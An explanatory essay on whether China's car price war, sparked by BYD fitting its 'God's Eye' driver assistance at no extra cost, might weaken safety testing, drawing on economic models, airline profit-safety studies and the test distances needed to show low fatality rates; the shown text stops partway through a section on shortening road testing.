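# Safety assurance when price wars make AI features a commodity

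## Driver assistance, safety assurance and the price war in China

Driver assistance is equipment that does part of the driving while a person stays in charge of the car. The most common modern form steers, brakes and accelerates together. Engineers call this Level 2, and Chinese rules call it combined driver assistance. Buyers used to pay extra for it, mostly on expensive cars. In February 2025 BYD, a Chinese company and the world's leading maker of electric cars, began fitting almost all its models, including the cheapest, with a version that can follow a route on motorways, and kept its prices the same.

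BYD did this in the middle of a price war that had begun around 2023. Economists call a product a commodity when buyers treat rival versions as interchangeable, which pushes the price down towards the cost of supply. Driver assistance in China has moved a good way in that direction. But part of the cost of supplying it comes from testing the system before release, monitoring how it performs in customers' cars and correcting its misjudgments, none of which buyers see. A company with little profit might be tempted to do less of this work and to claim more for the system than the evidence supports. It is harder to establish whether Chinese carmakers have actually done either, and the answer depends a good deal on what a Level 2 system can do.

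### Who is driving

In 2014 SAE International, an association of engineers, launched the scale of driving automation that most of the industry uses. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, sorts the levels by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 feature does both at once, for instance by keeping the car centered in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. At Levels 0 to 2 the person is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and must supervise constantly. From Level 3 up, the person is not driving while the feature is on, though at Level 3 they must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car never requires this but works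 only under limited conditions, such as a driverless taxi confined to one city. A Level 5 car would work everywhere.

The important distinction is therefore between Levels 2 and 3, and it depends on who has the duty to watch the road, not on how capable the car seems to its occupants.

China's 2021 national standard also draws the line between Levels 2 and 3. It calls Levels 1 and 2 "assisted driving" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving", according to a reposted explainer, 天天值得买's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026), which finds SAE's name for Level 2, roughly "partial automation", too vague. China's technical committee for vehicle standards gave a fuller definition in the official note to a draft safety standard, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). A Level 2 system continuously controls the car's sideways and forward motion within its operating conditions, meaning the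 roads, speeds, weather and situations for which its maker designed it. It can also detect and respond to *some* of the objects and events on the road, so a system can meet the definition and still miss a traffic cone or a stalled lorry, because the driver is supposed to be looking out for them.

Navigation-assisted driving, sold as "navigate on autopilot" or NOA, is still Level 2. Once the driver enters a destination, the car changes lanes, overtakes and takes the right exit on the motorway without further instruction. City versions also handle junctions and traffic lights. The driver must still be ready to step in without being asked. According to Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026), only at Level 3 may the driver wait for a request. After an hour in which the car has managed every merge, however, a driver may understandably think it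 has taken over the job. The committee's note attributes a series of crashes in China both to systems that were not capable enough and to drivers who misused them. These causes are hard to separate with NOA, because a system that handles nearly every situation gives its driver very little practice in anticipating the ones it can't.

Carmakers tend to sell automatic emergency braking under the same brand name as navigation assistance, but emergency braking intervenes only briefly, so it does not make a car Level 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash-avoidance features in cars at any level. Good results for emergency braking are therefore not evidence that the same car's navigation assistance is safe.

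### What it takes to show that a system is safe

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and takes assurance to mean grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. Safety assurance therefore means producing and maintaining evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some risk always remains, because a car drives in an open world and its developers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. The paper is about self-driving cars, but the two main bodies of practice it draws on also apply to Level 2, and the Chinese draft required both kinds of evidence from makers of driver assistance.

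One of them is functional safety, the subject of the international standard ISO 26262. It deals with faults, such as a loose camera cable or a failure in the computer that controls the steering. Engineers list what could break and rate each resulting hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation comes up and whether the driver could still control the car. They then build in ways to detect the failure and fall back to something safe. At Level 2, an attentive driver makes many failures controllable, so the argument for safety relies on the driver being attentive, which may not be the case. Under the draft from China's standards committee, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会, a test laboratory would also inject faults while the system was running to check whether the fallback works as the maker's documents describe.

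The other, safety of the intended function, belongs to ISO 21448, and here nothing has broken. Nolte and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A car drives down a city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. Every sensor and every line of code does what its designers intended. The car simply follows its lane at a speed from which it cannot stop in time, because nobody wrote into the specification that parked vehicles create hidden areas and that hidden areas can contain people. The analysis separates the parts of this failure:

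- the functional insufficiency: the car cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do
- the specification insufficiency behind it: the requirements leave out hidden areas
- the triggering condition: a pedestrian stands in a hidden area.

To reduce the risk, engineers add hidden areas to the car's internal model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. If the car uses a machine-learning model for perception, someone also has to collect and label training images that contain such areas. This work takes skilled people and time, but a buyer comparing two cars in a showroom would see no sign of it. Cheaper sensors may detect less than expensive ones even if they break no more often, and ISO 21448 covers that limitation.

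Before release, the maker has to check this analysis through validation, which uses testing and further analysis to show whether a system is safe enough in the conditions it will meet. Validation can include test-track trials, drives on public roads and simulation. Xiao Lingyun, a division head at the recall centre of China's market regulator, told the trade press that current tests largely follow the standards, while cars meet non-standard conditions on real roads every day, and that oddly shaped objects remain a problem. Regulators therefore collect accident reports and turn what they learn from the crashes into new test scenarios, according to Gasgoo.

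This is a form of field monitoring, the collection and analysis of incidents and performance data from products already in use. For Nolte and colleagues, the need for it follows directly from the open world in which cars operate. If experience on the road contradicts an assumption made in development, the company has to reassess the risk and send out an update. In severe cases, a good safety culture requires it to be able to ground the fleet until it has a remedy. Assurance is therefore a running cost, because a carmaker collects the price of a car once but owes this work for as long as the car is on the road. About 61 million passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance by the end of August 2026, according to a headline in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报, *截至今年8月底，国内约6100万辆乘用车搭载组合驾驶辅助功能*.

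Countries differ in who checks the evidence. China and the European Union use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle or component design before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator steps in afterwards with tests, investigations and recalls. China's handling of Level 3 is type approval at its strictest. In December 2025, the industry ministry conditionally approved Level 3 cars from two manufacturers. 唐 and 周 (2025) reported for the news agency Xinhua that officials had assessed the companies' capabilities, safety processes and test results, and had limited the function to typical, low-risk stretches of road.

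Type approval should limit the effect of a price war, but only where the authority demands evidence, because competition cannot push carmakers below that requirement. China had no mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance until the summer of 2026, and that standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported. For almost two years after BYD's announcement, carmakers could largely decide how much evidence to produce beyond what the general rules required.

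### God's Eye at no extra price

On 10 February 2025, at its headquarters in Shenzhen, BYD announced that it would equip its entire lineup with DiPilot, its driver-assistance system, popularly known as "God's Eye". TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, counted 21 refreshed models that got the system at the same prices as their predecessors. *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with God's Eye* (Monika) reports that they ranged from about 70,000 to 200,000 yuan, and that the cheapest was the Seagull, a small electric hatchback at 69,800 yuan, or a little under $10,000. *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars* (Lim, 2025) notes that BYD had previously kept assisted driving for models above $30,000.

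Each car got one of three tiers of God's Eye. The biggest difference is that only the upper two tiers have lidar, an expensive sensor that measures distances with laser light instead of judging them from camera images. The details below come from BYD (2025), newmobility.news' *BYD to equip all its cars with ‘God’s Eye’ advanced driver aid* and ArenaEV, a site about electric cars. Computing power is in TOPS, trillions of operations per second.

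| Tier | Cars | Sensors | Computing power | Navigation assistance at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (DiPilot 600) | Yangwang, the luxury brand | three lidars | 600 TOPS | motorways and city streets |
| B (DiPilot 300) | Denza, Fang Cheng Bao, some dearer BYD models | one lidar | 300 TOPS | motorways and city streets, on some models |
| C (DiPilot 100) | the 21 cheaper models | no lidar; 12 cameras (three facing forward), 5 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors | about 100 TOPS, going by the name | motorways and urban expressways |

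The system in the Seagull was a motorway assistant. For city traffic, BYD promised tier C a narrower mode by the end of 2025, one that drives fixed, frequently used routes such as a commute. Wang Chuanfu, BYD's chairman, also said that the cheap cars would later get full city navigation through a wireless software update, again without a price rise. Cars already on the road would then have to handle a much harder task than they did at purchase, with the same cameras and radars. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the rival brand EPICLAND, argued in November 2026 that cameras have blind spots at night, in rain and with small objects. As a competitor he has an interest in saying so, but a sensor set that is adequate on a motorway with clear markings may still be inadequate at a crossing full of scooters. Establishing whether it is adequate requires validation in each setting.

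BYD did not charge extra for tier C, which cost about 3,000 yuan a car according to brokerage reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's BYD to Equip Its New God's Eye Self-Driving System*. Analysts at Citic Securities had expected BYD to raise prices by that amount and to offer the system only on models priced from 150,000 yuan. Tesla charged Chinese owners 64,000 yuan for its own package, nearly the price of a Seagull, although by Lim's account it was still waiting for permission to switch the service on. Before BYD's move, Xpeng, a younger Chinese carmaker, had offered similar motorway functions since early 2021 and had cut its prices sharply with the MONA M03 in 2024. BYD's move mattered because of the company's size, as it had sold nearly 4.3 million cars the year before.

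Lim reported that in Hong Kong the next day, shares of Li Auto fell by 6%, Xpeng by 9% and Geely by 10%, while BYD's rose to a record before ending the day slightly down. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with investors expecting the feature to cost every carmaker money and give none a lasting advantage. Lim thought the move could restart the price war. Wang compared smart driving to a seat belt or an airbag, something every car would soon have. The comparison is reasonable on price, since nobody pays separately for a seat belt, but weaker on safety, because an airbag, unlike driver assistance, does not rely on the driver paying attention.

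### How far it has spread

In January 2026, *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers* (Li, 2026) described driver assistance in China as a must-have across whole ranges of electric cars. According to industry ministry figures collected by Gasgoo, the share of new passenger cars in China with Level 2 driver assistance rose from 16.2% in 2020 to 64.9% in 2025. For 2026, the ministry reported in July that the share was 70.5%, with navigation-assisted driving at 34.2%.

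BYD's announcement explains at most part of this. The share had grown by almost ten percentage points a year on average since 2020, and BYD itself already had more than 4.4 million Level 2 cars on the road when it presented God's Eye. In 2025, Level 2 spread to cheaper cars and gained more functions. Internet Info Agency (2026), citing the data firm QuestAuto, reports that among electric and hybrid cars under 100,000 yuan, the share with Level 2 rose from 17.4% to 37.8% during the year. Among all electric and hybrid cars, the share with motorway navigation doubled to 48.0%, and the share with city navigation rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. These figures come from a single firm, and they are probably higher than the ministry's because they leave out petrol cars. They suggest that free driver assistance made the most difference among the cheapest cars.

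Zhang Xiaoyu, chief scientist of the carmaker Changan, says use of driver assistance across the industry lags behind installation because many owners do not trust it. But Huawei, which supplies driver assistance to several carmakers, reports that cars with one recent version of its system cover 60.8% of their distance with assistance on. If owners of cheap cars come to use assistance as much as Huawei's customers do, the distance driven under supervision will grow faster than the number of cars with the feature, and so will the number of rare situations that testing did not anticipate.

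### What carmakers earn

The best figures on profit come from Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, who publishes monthly calculations based on National Bureau of Statistics data. Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026) gives the series up to September 2026. 金融界's *崔东树解读汽车行业盈利* (2026), an analysis of Cui's November post, adds October and the older figure for comparison. Margin here means profit as a share of sales.

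| Period | Margin of the Chinese car industry |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8% |
| 2024 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 4.1% |
| January–October 2026 | 3.2% |
| *Single months:* December 2025 | 1.8% |
| September 2026 | 1.4% |
| October 2026 | 1.9% |

The 1.8% margin for December 2025, often quoted without a source, comes from the same official statistics, as Caixin Global's *China’s Car Market Posts Record Sales, but Profits Hit a Wall* (2026) confirms. The press called both that month and September 2026 a "record low", but margins were lower in April 2022, at 0.7%, when lockdowns closed factories, according to China Economic Review's *China’s car market posts record sales while profits down*. October is also usually a weak month, according to Cui, so the yearly figures are more reliable than those for single months. They fall steadily, while Chinese industry as a whole has higher margins, at 5.69% in the first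 ten months of 2026.

The numbers cover the whole supply chain, including parts makers, so they don't measure carmakers' profits alone. They also count some sales twice, since a battery appears in its maker's sales and again in the price of the car. As a result, Cui's figures per vehicle are 343,000 yuan in revenue, far more than a typical Chinese car costs, and 11,000 yuan in pre-tax profit. The 3,000 yuan for tier C is 4.3% of the Seagull's price, which happens to equal the industry's average margin in 2024. 金融界 fairly warns against applying the average to any one model, but the comparison suggests that 3,000 yuan is a significant amount on a car this cheap.

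Rising costs are squeezing carmakers along with the price war. Cui reports that metals, chips and energy have become more expensive, while discounts and hesitant buyers hold down revenue. Lithium carbonate for batteries more than doubled in price in the second half of 2025. That may partly explain why margins kept falling after February 2026, when the market regulator told carmakers not to sell below cost. Internet Info Agency (2026) had expected that step to end the price war. Cui advises carmakers to stop relying on price cuts and earn a premium from technology, but it is difficult to charge more for a technology that the market leader gives away.

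Profits also vary widely between carmakers. About 80% of the listed carmakers that had reported their 2025 results made a profit, according to Gasgoo's *Automakers' 2025 Financial Reports*. In the third quarter of 2026, the state-owned group SAIC earned 76.7% less than a year before and Changan made a loss, according to *China Auto Industry Profits Plunge 68%* (An, 2026). Chery, whose parent group sells 70% of its cars abroad, kept its profit for the first nine months level at 14.6 billion yuan, about 6% of revenue. Only some foreign carmakers are better off. Toyota had an operating margin of 9.1% in the six months to September 2025, but Ford expected 3.4% for the year, and the big German makers ranged from 0.2% to 6.5%. The industry average cannot show which carmakers were short of money, so anyone who suspects a particular one of saving on safety work has to check that company's accounts.

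## Why thin margins might weaken safety assurance

A carmaker that is short of money can cut spending in many areas, such as advertising or seat fabric, so the claim that it will cut testing and monitoring in particular needs an argument. The usual one starts from the idea that driver assistance has become a commodity.

### Commodity, free feature or bundle

A product is a commodity if a seller that raises its price slightly, while its competitors don't, loses nearly all its customers. Wheat of a given grade is an example. A feature offered at no extra charge isn't necessarily a commodity. Hotels often include breakfast, for instance, and guests still prefer the hotel with the better one. Breakfast is then a bundled feature, which means customers can get it only with something else, and the room price includes its cost. BYD's basic God's Eye is bundled in the same way. Seagull buyers see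 no charge for it, but its cost of about 3,000 yuan has to come out of the price of the car or BYD's profit.

Driver assistance is only partly a commodity. About 70% of new cars in China have some form of Level 2, and buyers probably see little difference between one maker's lane centering and another's. City navigation is much less uniform. Fewer cars have it, versions differ in sensors and computing power, and a passenger can feel which one drives better. Cars themselves are not commodities either, since people care about brand, size and looks.

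However, the argument requires only that better testing doesn't let a carmaker charge more for a system, which is a weaker condition than the system being a true commodity. Even a distinctive system can meet this condition if buyers can see what makes it distinctive but can't see the testing.

### The argument in four premises

1. Safety assurance costs money.
2. Buyers cannot see how much of it a carmaker has done.
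3. Carmakers under price pressure cut what buyers cannot see.
4. Liability, reputation and regulation do not fully correct this.

If all four claims hold, a price war leaves cars with less safety assurance than buyers would have paid for if they could see it. But each claim is a matter of degree, and the most doubtful is that carmakers cut what buyers cannot see.

Few dispute that assurance costs money. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, a paper about certifying an open chip design for cars, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers' work accounts for most of the cost of certification, and hardware for much less. Engineers work out how each part could fail and whether the car would detect the failure, inject faults, check that their software tools are reliable, and write up the evidence for outside assessors. The paper's cost formula adds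 up six such items, including recertification after each over-the-air update, but it contains no measured costs.

Suppose a carmaker spends 500 million yuan a year on validation, a round number invented for illustration. That is 5,000 yuan a car if it sells 100,000 cars a year, and 125 yuan if it sells 4 million. Suppose also that each car sells for 100,000 yuan and that the company's margin is 1.8%, the Chinese industry's figure for December 2025. The company then makes a profit of 1,800 yuan per car after all costs, including validation.

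### What buyers can't see

The classic account of hidden quality, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), considers used cars whose owners know how good they are and whose buyers don't. In his numerical example, restated in yuan, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 20,000 yuan, and any buyer would value the same car 50% more. At a price of 10,000 yuan, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth 5,000 yuan to its owner and 7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 10,000. If the price drops to 7,500, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car on offer is worth only 5,625 yuan to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so the market collapses, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

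The owner of a used car is stuck with whatever quality it has, but a maker of new cars decides how much to test them. If a careful carmaker gets no reward for its care, it can become less careful instead of leaving the market.

Buyers of many products learn about quality by using them. They notice a noisy appliance motor within a week, for example, and economists call this an experience quality. Thorough testing is better described as a credence quality, which buyers cannot judge even after buying and using the product. Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) credits the idea to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) and illustrates it with brake shoes. If a garage replaces them too early, the new ones work just as well as they would after a necessary replacement, so the customer never finds out that the repair was unnecessary.

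Another invented example shows why testing belongs in this category. Suppose one driver-assistance system causes a serious crash every 100 million kilometers, and a less well-tested one causes a serious crash every 50 million. An owner who drives 100,000 kilometers with assistance on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a crash with the better system and a 1 in 500 chance with the worse one. About 998 of every 1,000 people who own the worse system will never have such a crash, so they will have no reason to complain.

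Buyers will notice a car that brakes for no reason or hesitates during a lane change, and they will tell their friends. Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to fix frequent faults, and some of that work also makes the car safer. The argument that buyers cannot see differences in quality applies fully only to rare failures, such as cameras misidentifying an oddly shaped obstacle once in several million kilometers.

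### Why reputation needs a margin

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when a company that wants to keep selling cars won't risk its reputation to save a little on testing. In the paper's model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers care only about money. Customers can't judge the product before they buy, but if a company cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and never buy its high-quality product again.

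Companies cheat on quality whenever the price only just covers the cost of providing it. An honest company then makes no profit, now or later, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, while cheating brings a one-time gain. Reputation protects quality only if the price leaves a continuing profit worth more than that gain.

A simplified version assumes that the company sells the same number of cars whether it cheats or not. Let *m* be the margin on a car, *s* the amount per car that the company saves by skipping the work, and *r* the yearly interest rate. An honest company earns *m* per car every year, which is worth *m/r* today. A company that cheats earns *m + s* per car for one year and then nothing, which is worth *(m + s)/(1 + r)*. Honesty is worth more as long as *s* is less than *m/r*. At 5% interest, *m/r* is twenty times the margin, or 36,000 yuan on a margin of 1,800. In this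 version, even the small carmaker in the example, which could save 5,000 yuan a car, should stay honest.

But it is far too optimistic to assume that everyone finds out within a year when safety is a credence quality. Suppose the public discovers the cheating with probability *d* each year. The cheat collects *m + s* a year until then, which is worth *(m + s)/(r + d)*, so honesty is more profitable only if *d* is greater than *r × s/m*. The table applies this extended model to the two carmakers, at 5% interest and at three margins recorded in the Chinese car industry.

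| Margin on a 100,000-yuan car | Chance of discovery per year needed to keep a maker of 100,000 cars honest | The same for a maker of 4 million cars |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 yuan (2017) | 3.2% | 0.08% |
| 3,200 yuan (January–October 2026) | 7.8% | 0.20% |
| 1,800 yuan (December 2025) | 13.9% | 0.35% |

A thinner margin makes cheating harder to deter, as the argument requires, but in this example size matters far more than the margin does.

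The table probably exaggerates the temptation for an established carmaker. The margin that matters in Klein and Leffler's argument is the price minus the costs a company could recover by closing down and selling its assets. A car factory can't easily make anything else, and a disgraced brand is worth very little, so a carmaker whose accounts show a margin of 1.8% may still have a great deal to lose. But a company that doubts it will survive attaches little value to profits it may not be around to collect. If it has a one in four chance of going under each year, the chance of discovery needed to deter it rises at least sixfold. For the small carmaker with 1,800 yuan a car, almost any realistic chance of being found out would be too low.

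More competition doesn't necessarily lower quality. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models a market where the price is fixed and sellers choose their quality. Buyers see only an imperfect signal of that quality, such as a magazine's test result, and choose the product with the best signal. With more rivals, a seller that skimps on quality is less likely to have the best signal, so extra competition either raises quality or makes buyers more willing to trust the products on offer.

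Two conditions limit how far this helps with driver assistance. Adding sellers achieves nothing if the signals are too noisy, and for rare failures they are very noisy. The incentive to provide quality also depends on how much extra quality costs relative to the profit on each sale, because a seller that earns almost nothing on a sale has little reason to spend money to win it. Wolitzky leaves out price competition, but lowering the price at the same quality reduces that profit and so weakens the incentive. Many rivals might produce very good systems if prices are stable and public tests are informative, but a price war is much less likely to do so when nobody outside the company can measure rare failures.

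### What liability and regulation leave uncorrected

Courts could in principle make up for what buyers can't see by making carmakers pay for every crash that better testing would have prevented. This is difficult at Level 2 because the driver is responsible for watching the road. A carmaker can blame the driver's inattention, and the injured person then has to show that a defect in the system contributed to the crash, usually with data that the carmaker holds. Damages also deter a nearly bankrupt company less than a healthy one, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

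A crash can also damage the reputation of other companies. If people respond by distrusting driver assistance in general, the company that caused the crash loses only some of the sales, and its more careful rivals lose the rest. Klein and Leffler note that quality declines for this reason when customers can't tell which firm made a product. Car buyers know the car's brand, but they may not know which supplier wrote the software or whether a rival's system would have avoided the same crash.

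Regulation works more directly, by reducing the amount a company can save. In Klein and Leffler's model, a company that cheats can't lower quality past the point where customers would recognize it on sight. A legal minimum that inspectors enforce raises this floor. Cheating then saves less, so a smaller profit margin is enough to keep a company honest. China's mandatory standard applies only from 2027. If it covers the work carmakers would otherwise skip, the argument that thin margins might weaken safety assurance was stronger for the cars of 2025 and 2026 than it will be for later ones.

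### Large and small carmakers

Most validation work costs the same however many cars a company sells, and this is the best reason to doubt that cheap driver assistance is badly tested. The large carmaker in the example, which is about the size of BYD, would raise its margin from 1,800 to 1,925 yuan a car by skipping all validation. It would risk 7.2 billion yuan of yearly profit to save 500 million. A luxury brand that sells 100,000 cars has to recover forty times as much per car to do the same work, so a cheap, popular car could well have the better-tested system. The popular car also collects more data because more people drive it.

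The small carmaker would raise its margin from 1,800 to 6,800 yuan. If BYD charges nothing for driver assistance, a small rival that matches it has to cover the 5,000 yuan some other way. It can charge more for the car and lose customers, or leave the feature out and probably lose them as well. It can also buy a finished system from a supplier such as Huawei, which spreads the development cost over several carmakers. This solves much of the problem, but each model has its own brakes and camera positions, so somebody still has to check the system in each one. BYD also has to repeat some work for each model, and its cheapest tier went into 21 models at once.

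Thin margins are most worrying at a small company that develops its own system and matches the market leader's price. If the price war drives such companies out, the survivors can spread the cost of testing over more cars. The danger is greatest in the years before that, when a failing company has the most to gain from savings that nobody notices.

### What happened at airlines

Whether poorer companies are less safe can be tested on airlines, because their accounts are available and accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She controlled for the number and average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international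 flights, the risks of flying in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That is evidence against the alternative explanation that some airlines simply have managers who are better at both profit and safety.

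The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the large ones, but accidents were too rare to prove that the groups differed. Incidents, which are hazards that did not end in serious injury or damage, are more common, and Rose had reports of them from 26 airlines for 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at large airlines higher profits were associated with more. Reports are a poorer measure than accidents because airlines can fail to report incidents. If struggling airlines fail to report them more often, the true effect at small airlines is larger than Rose's figures.

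Earlier studies of the big American airlines had found little connection between finances and accidents. Rose plausibly attributes this to their small samples. But her own data also show no clear effect for large airlines, so the older results may be correct for companies of that size. Either way, the pattern fits the argument from scale fairly well. Rose suggests that the safety regulator may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines had easier access to money.

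A later study complicates the idea that less profit means less safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's performance was above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible reason is that managers just short of a target can reach it with small cuts, while managers too far short to reach it gain nothing from such cuts. If carmakers behave the same way, those making heavy losses may not be the greatest safety concern.

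The margin of the Chinese car industry fell by 4.6 percentage points between 2017 and the first ten months of 2026. If accidents responded as they did at the airlines Rose studied, which is a large assumption, a fall of that size would mean about 5% more accidents on average and 10% to 14% more at the smaller companies. Those increases would be worth preventing, but they would not amount to a collapse in safety. The effect could be larger for driver assistance, because investigators look into every airline accident and regulators inspected airlines throughout the period.

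Neither the airline studies nor the Chinese profit figures show that thin margins led any carmaker to cut testing. Yicai Global reports that Cui Dongshu, who compiles the profit figures, lists research and development among the costs that carmakers find hard to reduce. This is slight evidence against cuts to engineering budgets, but research and development also covers batteries, motors and much else, and a company can keep the total steady while moving people from validation to new features. To settle the question, someone would have to compare a carmaker's spending on validation, or its hours of testing per software release, before and after its margin fell.

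### What cheap bundles add to safety

A fair assessment also has to count the crashes that cheap equipment prevents. Automatic emergency braking usually comes in the same package as driver assistance, and it has a large effect. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from a partnership between carmakers and the American road safety regulator, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. To account for differences in how much people drive, it compared crashes that a feature should prevent with crashes it should not affect.

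| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | running into the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (crashes with injuries only) | 10.0% |

The figures for ordinary emergency braking are precise, with a margin of error under one percentage point for all crashes. The pedestrian figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.2%, but it may be more relevant in a Chinese city full of scooters. The PARTS data covered which features a car had when it left the factory but not whether they were switched on, and American results may not apply exactly to Chinese cars and roads.

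PARTS also looked at lane centering, one of the two functions that make a system Level 2. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping, which only step in when the car drifts, had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars that also had lane centering had 4.4% fewer, so there is no sign that the continuous steering reduced these crashes further.

IIHS (2024), the research institute of the American car insurers, came to a similar conclusion about whole Level 2 systems. Cars with Nissan's system ran into the vehicle in front 62% less often than cars with no crash avoidance equipment, compared with 49% less often for cars that had only collision warning and emergency braking. But the system's advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it. Cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and their advantage was greatest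 in the dark. IIHS's president compared Level 2 to power windows, as a convenience with no proven effect on safety. The cars were five to eleven years old at the time, so the study can't rule out that current navigation assistance does better.

Nearly all the measured benefit of these packages therefore comes from emergency braking. Yicai Global's *China Plans to Make AEBS Mandatory in Vehicles* reports that nearly 57% of passenger cars in China came with it in the first two months of 2025, and that the share was lower among models under 80,000 yuan. A price war that puts emergency braking into cheap cars a few years early will prevent many crashes, which could outweigh some loss of care in testing the navigation features. But carmakers don't have to offer the two together, and a Seagull with emergency braking and no navigation assistance would keep most of the known benefit. SESEC's *First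 Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* reports that China will make emergency braking compulsory for light vehicles from 1 January 2028, so the price war's benefit is limited to cars that would otherwise have gone without it until then.

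## Validation before sale: how much testing is enough

To judge whether a carmaker tests too little, we need some idea of how much testing is enough. For fatal crashes, a short calculation gives a minimum distance, which is far more than a fleet of test cars can drive before launch.

### Three times the distance

Suppose that cars using a driver-assistance system have fatal crashes at an average rate of *r* per kilometer. If the rate is constant and one crash doesn't make another more or less likely, the number of crashes in *N* kilometers follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* crashes is

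P(k) = (rN)ᵏ e⁻ʳᴺ / k!

If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per kilometer, the probability that test cars cover *N* kilometers without one is e⁻ʳᴺ. After such a crash-free record, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which this probability is 5%. Solving e⁻ʳᴺ = 0.05 gives *rN* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit, the cars therefore have to drive about three times the average distance between fatal crashes at that limit without having one.

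American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one per 134 million kilometers. Showing that a system does no worse takes about 400 million kilometers without a death. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 kilometers a year would need 40 years to cover that distance. The distance is slightly longer if the measure is fatal crashes instead of deaths, because some crashes kill more than one person. It is longer still for a motorway assistant, because motorways are safer than other roads.

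*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (440 million kilometers) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Even a system twice as safe as the limit will probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 400 million kilometers without a death. If there is a death, the company has to start a new test. It can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass by luck. The company could instead plan from the outset for a longer test that allows one death, which takes about 640 million kilometers.

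The formula also appears in ISO 21448, the standard for systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. Its worked example uses 67% confidence, but the standard does not require any particular level (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). The 400 million kilometers would fall to 150 million at 67% confidence and rise to about 620 million at 99%. A carmaker in a hurry could choose 67%, though doing so without a good reason may look like negligence, according to the same paper.

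Customers cover such distances quickly. A million owners who each drive 10,000 kilometers a year with assistance on will together cover 400 million kilometers in about 15 days. A company that sells first and measures safety afterwards gets its evidence almost free, but its customers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

### How engineers shorten the distance

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could replace it completely. Several can still reduce it a great deal if their assumptions hold.

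One way to reduce the testing needed is to count something more common than deaths. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason kills someone only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver reacts too late, and the collision is severe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these things happen in 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 100 cases. One false braking in 20,000 then ends in a death, so a limit of one death per 134 million kilometers becomes one false braking per 6,700 kilometers. About 20,000 kilometers of testing without a false braking would be enough.

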